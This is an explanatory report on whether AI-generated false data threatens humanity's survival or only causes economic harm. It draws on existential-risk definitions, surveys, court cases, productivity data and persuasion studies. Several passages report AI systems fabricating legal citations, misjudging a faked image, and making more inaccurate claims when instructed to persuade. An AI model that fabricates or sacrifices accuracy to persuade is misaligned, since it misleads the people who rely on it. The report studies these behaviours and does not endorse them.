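# Is AI-generated false data an existential threat or only an economic harm?

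## What the two sides claim

False data are statements, records, images or measurements that misrepresent the world, by mistake or on purpose. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce them in large quantities. Chatbots make mistakes in fluent prose, and people use the same systems to forge documents, voices and figures. Almost everyone agrees that this does harm, but they disagree about how much it could do. One side argues that false data waste time and money but cannot end the world, however large the losses. The other argues that societies that lose track of what is true may, over years, make the wrong decisions about matters their survival depends on.

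The question reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI. The signatories wanted a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says they did not want to halt all AI research. The drafters asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and untruth. The same short list of questions included one about losing control of civilisation, but the drafters did not argue that the one leads to the other.

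### Three kinds of false data

AI can produce false information without anyone meaning to deceive. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents in a shipping dispute, and it supplies a made-up judgment. If the lawyer passes the case on in good faith, the result is misinformation, which is false or misleading information that people spread without intent to deceive.

Deliberate fabrication is disinformation, which differs from misinformation only in the intent to deceive. For example, a campaign worker might clone a rival candidate's voice and use it to announce that the candidate is withdrawing.

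Synthetic data can be mistaken for real measurements. For example, a ministry pays a contractor to survey maize yields on 500 farms. The contractor visits none of them and has a language model write 500 plausible rows, which the ministry files as observations. This can also happen without fraud. An analyst may fill gaps in a table with modelled values and label them properly, but a colleague then copies the table without the labels.

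Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies misinformation, drew a similar line between error and deceit in Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation*. Starbird said that generative AI produces plausible content with "little regard for accuracy", and that it also makes disinformation campaigns very cheap, including messages for narrow audiences. Starbird also warned that manipulators may plant fabricated material where AI developers will collect it, so that the models repeat it.

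The kinds differ most in how much time and money it takes to verify them. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a judgment does not exist. A cloned voice takes more work to check because the forger was trying to avoid detection. The invented maize yields may be the hardest to catch, since the model has learned what yields look like and the only sure test is to visit the farms. The very few people who read that table may be the ones who decide how much grain to import.

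### What "existential" means

The strict sense of "existential" comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and by intensity, which is endurable if victims can recover or find ways to live with the harm, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but expressly excludes new dark ages, though they would be terrible.

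Four cases show how high this bar is.

A recession falls well short of an existential threat in Bostrom's classification. He gives a recession in one country as an example of a local, endurable harm, and he counts even major global recessions as endurable.

A lost election is not an existential threat either, because it affects one country and the voters can reverse it. If the winners abolish elections, it becomes a case of dictatorship.

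A famine is harder to dismiss because it kills people, but the test for an existential threat applies to humanity as a whole. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, according to figures Ord gave in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Europe recovered, and Bostrom lists the plague among disasters that did not determine humanity's long-term fate. To meet the test, a famine would have to be worldwide and leave the survivors unable ever to rebuild.

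Whether a dictatorship is an existential threat depends on how long it lasts and how much of the world it rules. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, and a stable, repressive world government as existential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord called the second "a world in chains". A permanent tyranny over a single nation would fall between the two, because it would be terminal for its subjects but not for humankind.

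Whether a harm is existential depends on its reach and irreversibility, not on the amount of suffering it causes. Bostrom adds that calling a harm "endurable" does not mean it is acceptable.

In ordinary speech, "existential" has a looser meaning. When people call disinformation an existential threat to democracy, they mean that democracy might cease to exist. That can be true, and very serious, even if humanity's long-term prospects remain intact. "The end of the world" is also used loosely. People generally mean some collapse of civilisation, but according to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse qualifies only if it is global and irreversible. Much of the dispute over false data comes from one side using the strict sense and the other the loose one.

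The strict sense is not entirely settled either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveyed rival definitions and asked, among other things, whether the loss should be defined in terms of potential or expected value. If any huge loss of expected value is an existential catastrophe, an event that sharply raises the odds of extinction is already one, before anyone has died. This report uses potential, as Bostrom and Ord do.

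### Risk factors

Something that falls short of an existential catastrophe can still be what Ord calls an existential risk factor. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* credits him with defining this as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, also count anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to one.

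In the 80,000 Hours interview Ord explained how to measure a factor. Imagine a button that removes it from the coming century, and ask how far the total risk would fall:

size of the factor = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe with the factor gone)

Ord's example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war need not destroy humanity, but it would wreck cooperation and encourage states to build worse weapons. Ord puts total existential risk over the century at about one in six, and estimates that ruling out great-power war would remove a tenth of it. The possibility of such a war therefore adds about one in sixty, far more than the risk from asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly. Ord presents the sizes of these factors as guesses, and they need not add up to the total because the factors' effects overlap.

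### What the Global Risks Report ranks

People who think false data threaten civilisation often cite the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings and surveys experts every year about future risks. Its latest report, the *Global Risks Report 2026*, ranks misinformation and disinformation second among 33 risks by expected severity over two years, behind geoeconomic confrontation (the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures as weapons), and fourth over ten years. When asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 7% of respondents chose misinformation and disinformation, placing them fifth.

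These rankings are high, but the respondents were not ranking existential risk in the strict sense. The World Economic Forum sets a lower threshold, defining a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", whether or not the harm is permanent. Economic downturn, the kind of harm Bostrom calls endurable, ranks eleventh over two years. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which figure in many extinction scenarios, miss the top ten on both time horizons.

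The Forum collected the answers in August and September 2025 and kept 1,302 of them. It then averaged the severity scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, that 1,105 people gave. The averages are a useful measure of how worried experts are, but they include no estimate of how false data would cause harm.

It also covers only part of the subject. The Forum defines misinformation and disinformation as persistent false information that spreads widely through media networks and shifts public opinion towards distrust of facts and authority. That could include the cloned voice but not the invented maize yields, which the public never sees.

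The World Economic Forum (2026) comes close to Ord's idea of a risk factor in one line of an article on digital safety, which calls misinformation and disinformation "seemingly the risk that catalyses or worsens all other risks on the list". The survey gives this claim limited support, however. When respondents linked each risk to the others it might trigger, inequality was the most interconnected, followed closely by economic downturn.

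### The productivity argument

The view that false data are only an economic harm seems to have no founding text. People express it more as an attitude than as a full argument, so the version here is a reconstruction.

1. People act on data. False data lead them into worse decisions, or force them to spend time checking.
2. Worse decisions and extra checking cost output.
3. These losses have a ceiling, because people who cannot trust a source can ignore it and decide as they would have done without it.
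4. People adapt. They learn which sources fail them, build better checks and punish liars.
5. So false data leave the world poorer than it would otherwise be, and do not end it.

The closest published argument to the economic-harm position is an opinion piece by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). Hanna and Bender call synthetic text a "pollutant of our information ecosystem" and dismiss the prospect of AI wiping out humanity as imaginary. But they are concerned with wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft more than lost output. They also expect the pollution to get worse over time, as trustworthy sources become harder to find and harder to trust once found, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people adapt.

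The distinction between harm and existential threat is common well beyond that article. According to Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by their reach and by whether society can recover. The paper lists misinformation among the social risks.

The argument looks strongest for ordinary commerce, where a firm that buys bad market research loses money and buys from someone else the next year. Its weakness is that the ceiling on losses protects only people who already distrust the source. A ministry that believes the invented maize yields and cancels its grain imports ends up worse off than a ministry with no survey. The argument also relies on the assumption that losses always add up in small amounts, like money, but in some decisions a single error could mean losing nearly everything.

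### The survival argument

The opposing case starts from those decisions.

1. Humanity has technologies that could destroy it, so its survival depends on collective decisions by governments, armed forces, health agencies and voters.
2. Good collective decisions depend on reliable information.
3. False data degrade that information. Some people believe the falsehoods, and others stop believing things that are true.
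4. The damage may build up faster than institutions repair it.
5. So false data could raise the probability of an existential catastrophe.

The dependence on collective decisions is the least controversial part. Ord illustrates it with the Soviet submarine B-59, which US warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether war had begun. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, and the launch was stopped only because the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard and refused consent. The problem on B-59 was missing information rather than false information, so the episode supports the first two premises but is not evidence for or against the third.

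Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen come closest to publishing the full argument for an existential threat. They hypothesize that effects of AI that researchers had documented by 2022, including its effects on information, can magnify known existential risks without any future leap in capability. They describe plausible causal pathways but do not quantify the effect.

Much depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Suppose false data add *a* units of damage to a society's shared information each year, and institutions repair a fixed share *r* of the existing damage. The damage then climbs until repair matches the inflow, at *a*/*r*. With 10 units of new damage a year and a repair rate of one fifth, it levels off at 50. On those assumptions the productivity argument is right that the harm has a limit, although society may still be in poor shape at 50. The limit disappears if *a* keeps growing,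 or if the damage itself lowers *r*, for instance by discrediting the fact-checkers, courts and statistical offices that do the repairing. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which small harms weaken society until a shock breaks it, needs something like one of these conditions.

### How both conclusions can be true

The two conclusions are compatible, since one denies that false data end the world and the other asserts that they make it more likely that something else will. If false early case counts misled governments and an engineered pandemic then destroyed civilisation, the pathogen would be the direct cause and the false counts a risk factor.

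As an invented example, if removing AI-generated false data lowered Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century by 1% of its value, false data would account for about one chance in 600, or 0.17 percentage points. That is near the bottom of the 0.1% to 1% range that Ord guessed for climate change as a risk factor in the 80,000 Hours interview. In this example, false data would never destroy humanity on its own, and nearly all the observable harm would be economic, but it would still deserve serious attention as a risk to human survival.

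An economic harm could also raise the risk of an existential catastrophe. A loss of output large enough to stall the world economy for decades could strain relations between states and leave them less able to deal with other threats. Slower growth could conceivably lower the risk instead, by delaying dangerous technologies.

This reconciliation is too easy, which is a problem for the survival argument. Nearly everything that makes societies work better or worse has some effect on existential risk. Ord called the idea of a risk factor "a dangerous observation" because people can use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, and attention drifts from specific, neglected threats to causes that everyone supports anyway. Ord also doubted stories that need two unlikely disasters to coincide, since two independent one-in-a-hundred events happen together once in ten thousand. A factor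 matters more if it is widespread and makes the largest risks somewhat worse. People who make the survival argument have to show that false data do this by more than a trivial amount. Those who make the productivity argument still need to show that the ceiling on losses holds when the people relying on the data command arsenals or run epidemic surveillance.

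## How false data lowers productivity

People pay for information because it helps them choose. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with it than without it. This definition can be used to quantify the damage when some of the information is false.

### What a report is worth

Suppose an investor can buy into a project that is equally likely to gain or lose 100. If she declines, she gets 0. Without more information about the project, investing is also worth 0 on average, so she has no reason to prefer either choice.

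Now give her a report on the project that is right 90% of the time. She invests if it is favourable and declines if it is not. Half the reports are favourable, and when she invests on one she gains 100 nine times in ten and loses 100 the tenth time, for an average of 80. The other half of the time she gets 0, so the report is worth 40. A report that was never wrong would be worth 50. If *q* is the share of reports that are right, then:

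value of following the report = ½ × [100*q* − 100(1 − *q*)] = 100*q* − 50

Suppose an analyst has a chatbot write 30% of the reports without looking at the projects, which makes those reports random noise. They are right half the time by chance, so accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, and the value falls to 28. The investor is still better off reading the reports than ignoring them.

Deliberately reversing the reports is worse. If a rival gains access to the files and flips 60% of the honest reports, so that good projects look bad and bad ones look good, accuracy drops to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. An investor who keeps following the reports loses 8 on average and would do better to ignore them.

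| State of the source | Accuracy | Value to a user who trusts it | Value to a user who knows its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% noise | 78% | 28 | 28 |
| 60% reversed | 42% | −8 | 8 |
| All reversed | 10% | −40 | 40 |

The user who knows the accuracy does well even in the bottom rows because she can do the opposite of what the reports recommend, which makes a reliably wrong source as useful to her as a reliably right one.

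### The ceiling on losses

The productivity argument's ceiling on losses depends on that user being informed. If a source goes bad, she can ignore it and get 0, so she can lose at most the 40 that the honest reports were worth. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free evidence cannot, on average, make a decision-maker worse off if she judges its reliability correctly and picks the option with the best expected result.

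The investor who trusts the flipped reports misjudges their reliability and ends up 48 worse off than she was with honest reports. That loss is larger than the value of the honest reports to her.

In her line of work she would probably find out. She expects nine of every ten investments to pay off, but with the flipped reports only about four will. After ten projects she will be suspicious, and after twenty she should be certain. This kind of feedback lets people in ordinary business adapt to bad data. It is much weaker where outcomes are rare or arrive late. A health agency, for example, may go decades without learning whether its outbreak warnings were any good.

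Someone who isn't deceived by false data can lose at most the value of the information they stop using, but that loss can still be large when the stakes are high. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that would kill a million people, and that a timely warning would save 90% of them. A reliable warning system would then save 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000 lives a year on average. If the system contains so many false case reports that the agency sensibly stops using it, the loss is at most those 9,000 lives a year. The avoidable deaths would all occur in outbreak years, with 900,000 in each outbreak.

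Averaging outcomes also makes sense only if the decision-maker can keep making decisions after a mistake. An investor can recover from a series of losses, but no later success can make up for a nuclear launch ordered on a false warning.

### The cost of checking

Finding out how much of a source's data is false takes time and money. In the example with 60% of reports reversed, a check that restored the honest reports would turn the trusting investor's loss of 8 into a gain of 40, so she would benefit from paying up to 48 for it. But she won't pay for a check because she already trusts the reports.

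People also have to check true data to find the false. If five documents in a hundred contain a serious error and each document takes ten minutes to verify, checking them all takes 1,000 minutes, or 200 minutes per error found. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, each error takes 1,000 minutes to find, and a busy person may reasonably stop looking. More accurate AI could therefore lead to less checking. Many people already skip it. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report from their own global research that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They mention the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which had just apologised for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

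Generative AI has sped up writing more than checking. The contractor in the maize example can produce 500 rows in minutes, but the ministry would still have to send someone to the farms to check them. The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who checks the output. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work on to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut through padding or redo the job. Fourteen objected to colleagues who attach a warning that the text is AI-generated and needs checking. One of them called it "subcontracting the work to ME". If an unchecked summary goes to ten people, each of them may have to check it, when the sender could have checked it once.

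*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models the damage AI does to training data as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In its model of the whole economy, firms choose between AI and human workers, and their output becomes training data for later AI. No single firm takes account of its effect on this shared data. The paper estimates that AI-generated data contain only 8% as much new information as human data, based on experiments on model collapse, the loss of accuracy and diversity in models trained on earlier models' output. In the simulation, a fall in the price of AI at first lets it take over all production. Then the data deteriorate, AI becomes less useful, and the economy settles with AI doing about 70% of the work. A tax on AI use would improve the outcome if AI suppliers compete, but a subsidy would be better under a monopolist, who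 would already restrict use too much.

This model is about as close as the literature comes to formalizing the productivity argument, and the damage in it levels off. But it treats a mistake as a lower-quality product, so a catastrophe is not one of its possible outcomes.

### When bad sources drive out good ones

The calculations so far assume that honest reports stay available. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why they might not, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for people with good cars, who keep them. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars drop out, until in the extreme case nobody trades.

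The same can happen to reports. Say an honest report costs 30 to produce and is worth 40, as before, while a fake costs almost nothing and is worthless random noise. If buyers cannot tell them apart and 30% are fakes, the average report is worth 28, and nobody will pay more than that. Honest producers then lose at least 2 on every sale, so they stop. This raises the share of fakes and lowers the price again, until only fakes are left and nobody wants them. The collapse starts once more than a quarter of the reports are fake, because at a quarter the average report is worth only what an honest one costs to produce (40 × 0.75 = 30).

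Fakes existed long before AI, but AI makes them cheaper and more like the real thing. Akerlof's mechanism depends on both the price of fakes and how closely they resemble the real thing.

The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports on a 2026 article by the management professors Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport. They describe AI-written résumés flooding recruiters and AI-written job advertisements misleading applicants, until neither side trusts the hiring process. Holweg and Davenport call it "knowledge decay" when such material piles up inside a firm and staff stop believing internal documents. They drew the idea from existing evidence, and nobody has yet tested it in a controlled study.

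Academic publishing has a similar problem with survey papers, which summarise a field for other researchers. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), named after attacks that crash a website by flooding it with requests, describes overloaded reviewers and readers who have begun to doubt whether any given survey is serious work. These readers resemble Akerlof's buyers, who cannot tell good products from bad. Careful authors, like Akerlof's sellers of good products, could plausibly give up because nobody can tell their work apart, but the paper's evidence concerns readers and reviewers.

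Akerlof also described safeguards that keep real markets from collapsing, such as guarantees, brand names and licences, which let a buyer connect quality with a particular seller. People in most offices can already make a similar connection, because they know who sent them a bad memo.

### Workslop

The best-known attempt to estimate the cost of bad AI output is a survey by BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The researchers coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of them had received workslop in the previous month, and that each case took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Respondents guessed that 15.4% of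 all the work they received was workslop, and 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month for each employee who receives it. News reports and some of BetterUp's own material wrongly apply this figure to every employee. BetterUp's estimate that a firm of 10,000 workers loses about $9 million a year confirms the narrower reading, since it matches $186 × 12 months × the 40% of workers who receive workslop. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

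Even $9 million probably overstates the lost output, because it leaves out the time the sender saved. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives a slightly lower average of one hour and 51 minutes lost per case, only about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. On that basis, the recipient lost 111 minutes and the sender saved about 91, so the firm lost about 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent prompting. If everyone's time is worth the same, the $9 million falls to about $1.6 million before adding the prompting time.

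The figures also call for caution because they are all self-reported, including the salaries that the researchers used to convert hours into dollars, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* Recipients were guessing that AI had produced the work. People also produced useless work before 2022, and the survey has no baseline from that time for comparison. BetterUp's chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), which blames vague orders to use AI and overstretched staff, and recommends building trust and a sense of control over the tools. BetterUp sells that kind of help, so it has a commercial interest.

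Workslop is also an imperfect stand-in for false data, because it includes a bloated but accurate slide deck and excludes a well-written memo with a wrong number that nobody notices. The survey measures the cost of bad work that recipients caught, so it would miss the money the investor loses on flipped reports.

The researchers later extended the survey to nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK, finishing in March 2026. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. Each case still wasted roughly two hours. These figures are close to the American ones, which suggests the problem is not limited to one country, but they cannot show whether it is growing.

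In the original survey, 42% of recipients came to see the sender as less trustworthy, and about a third were less inclined to work with that person again. This loss of trust is bad for morale, but it is also the kind of adaptation we would expect if the productivity argument is right.

### Court filings and fraud

Courts provide harder evidence because judges write down what happened. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, two lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The greater loss was the time that the other side's lawyers and the court spent looking for cases that did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with AI-invented material, and it held more than 500 by the end of 2025. The database covers only cases in which someone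 noticed the invented material and a court wrote about it. It shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure the error rate or the cost.

These cases mostly show verification working, since the opposing side has every reason to look up a suspicious citation. But it does not always work, and mistakes may go uncaught if the person who is supposed to catch them also uses AI. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

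Fraud produces the largest single losses. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). National totals are much less certain. Deloitte's Center for Financial Services, part of a firm that advises banks, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The $12.3 billion cannot be a count of deepfake losses, because the FBI recorded only $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime that year.

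Stolen money is also different from lost output. Arup's $25 million went to the thieves, who can spend it. The economy loses the effort that goes into stealing and into preventing theft, such as call-backs, extra signatures and delayed payments, and the honest deals that people no longer dare to make. Fraud totals include the stolen money but leave out most of these losses.

### Costs against gains

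Most workers who complain about cleaning up after AI still think it helps them overall. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* describes a survey of more than 1,100 US business users of AI by Zapier, which sells automation software. Respondents spent an average of four and a half hours a week correcting or redoing AI output, but 92% said AI made them more productive. Workers without training spent less time on cleanup and were also less likely to report gains, so hours of cleanup partly reflect heavy use.

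Glean, another software vendor, ran a larger survey of 6,000 office workers in the US, the UK and Australia. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Botsitting* (2026), the workers reported that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that research by Workday, which sells personnel software, found that nearly 40% of the time saved was lost to rework. The pollster Gallup has less obvious reason than these vendors to find a problem that needs a product. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent users in Gallup's survey spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

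These self-reported hours probably overstate the gain in output. Saving 11 hours and spending 6.4 leaves a net saving of 4.6. If everyone on a 40-hour week did the same work in 35.4 hours, output per hour would rise by about 13%, and no national statistics show a rise close to that. People presumably spend some of the saved time on things other than extra output, and some of the reported saving may not be real. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial shows that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

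Studies that measure output directly have found productivity gains in some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. That figure already accounts for time lost to bad suggestions during the shift. By contrast, The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* mentions a Danish study of 25,000 employees that found AI had made no meaningful difference to wages or hours.

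The known costs of false data look smaller than the gains from AI, at least where someone has measured the gains. But the known costs don't include those of false data that nobody has detected.

### Output per hour

If false data were crippling the economy, the damage might show up in output per hour, the standard measure of labour productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first official estimate of US productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau raised that estimate to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

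So false data have not stopped productivity from growing at a healthy rate. That rules out an economy-wide disaster so far, but it is almost no help in estimating the harm. The bureau divides an index of real output by an index of hours worked, so the result combines the effects of everything that changes either one. If AI adds 1.5 points to growth and false data subtract half a point, growth is the same as if AI added one point and false data did no harm.

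It is also unclear whether AI accounts for much of the recent productivity growth. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, the economist Philip Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus run down. Reducing that surplus raises output per hour even without new technology. A productivity measure that adjusts for how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment grew by only 0.07% over the year to early 2026. Luck also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, and none predicted where productivity had sped up. However, his industry data stop at 2024, and he acknowledges that AI may be having effects at individual firms that are too small to move a whole industry. Industry data could hide losses from false data in the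 same way.

The workslop figures suggest that such a cost would be hard to detect. BetterUp's $9 million comes to about $900 a year for each of the 10,000 workers, or 1.3% of a $70,000 salary. Subtracting the time that senders saved leaves about 0.2%, which is less than the bureau's revision between its first and second estimates. A steady cost would also slow growth only in its first year, because after that the cost would no longer be changing.

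Some of the harm counts as output. If a client pays for a consultant's report before anyone notices its invented references, the full price counts toward total output, and a bad decision based on the report may not cost anything until years later. The nonfarm business productivity figure also leaves out general government, so it does not measure the work of a ministry that filed invented maize yields or a health agency that no longer trusts its case counts.

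## Does more false content mean more false belief?

The argument that false data threatens human survival depends on that data changing what people believe and then what they do, not on lost output. AI has made falsehoods very cheap to produce, but a false story that nobody reads does no harm, and one that reaches only people who already believed it may do little.

Most researchers who have studied whether more false content leads to more false belief were interested in elections, and asked whether fakes and chatbots can change votes. Their work doesn't address extinction, but it is still the most direct evidence on this question.

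### The demand for misinformation

The sceptics' main argument is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply makes little difference. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) points out that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, little of it behind a paywall, yet the average user sees very little of it. A small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption, and its members seek misinformation out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. More supply would find more readers only if people wanted misinformation they couldn't already get, and the researchers see no sign of that. Attention is also limited, so a new false story mostly takes readers from old ones.

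Suppose a man reads ten anti-vaccine posts a day and his neighbour, who gets her news from the BBC, reads none. If chatbots raise the number of such posts from ten thousand to ten million, he still reads ten and she still reads none.

The argument about quality is similar. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before people read more misinformation than reliable content. But that is a very high bar for harm. If people read 50 reliable stories for each misleading one, and AI makes the misleading ones twice as appealing, the ratio becomes 50 to 2. People still read far more reliable news, but they read twice as much misinformation as before.

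Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere. Another gap is that estimates of how much misinformation people see often rely on lists of unreliable websites, which miss false claims in photo captions, private messages or normally careful newspapers. Demand can also jump in the first hours of an epidemic or an attack, when nearly everyone wants information and reliable sources have little to offer.

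The biggest gap concerns AI's own mistakes, which the three researchers set aside because they saw no clear route from errors made for well-meaning users to a significant risk for society. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a picture is genuine wants the truth, so a lack of demand for misinformation doesn't protect them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, it asked models about an AI-generated image of an aircraft cabin window, supposedly from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out, and most said the image was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The 39 errors are a count and not an error rate, but they show falsehoods reaching people who weren't looking for them.

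### Trust, competition and better AI

Sceptics also doubt that falsehoods change many minds when people do see them. They argue that most false political beliefs do not come from online disinformation, because people were ignorant and biased long before social media, and those who share conspiracy theories usually distrusted the establishment first. That may well be right, but it is mainly an argument about the past, and a society's decisions can still get worse even if they are already poor.

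Persuasion also depends on trust. People dismiss claims that clash with what they already believe, pick sources they trust, and drop a surprising story if the BBC hasn't confirmed it by the next day. A publisher that wants a large audience also has rivals ready to expose its fabrications. These safeguards work best when somebody can check a claim quickly and has a reason to. They are weaker on social media, where people may remember a claim but forget who made it. Repetition alone also makes a statement seem slightly more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Some propagandists don't need anyone to believe them. They may only want people to stop trusting what they read, or to give guilty politicians an excuse to call real recordings fake (the liar's dividend).

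Finally, the sceptics argue that governments, large companies and mainstream media will have better AI than conspiracy theorists, so they can do everything conspiracy theorists do, but better. This is their weakest argument. True and false messages don't simply cancel out, and someone who receives both a real evacuation order and a convincing forgery may act on neither. If the establishment is wrong or lying, its better AI makes matters worse. Experiments also suggest that better AI gives a persuader only a modest advantage.

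### Conversations that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models which side to argue for, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, compared with about 7 points for a 200-word message from the same kind of model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

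Those effects are large for something that is supposed to be extremely hard. The results also bear on the argument about better AI, because training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. In a cheaper method, a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough for a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system could not run on a laptop, but a small organisation could easily afford it.

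The evidence on targeting favours the sceptics. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the British result. The British result is probably the safer guide because its sample was so large.

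The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims accurate, but more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all setups. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

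The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. So the false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims. The experiment measured agreement with political opinions, such as whether the government should adopt some policy, so we can't tell from it how many of the false claims people came to believe.

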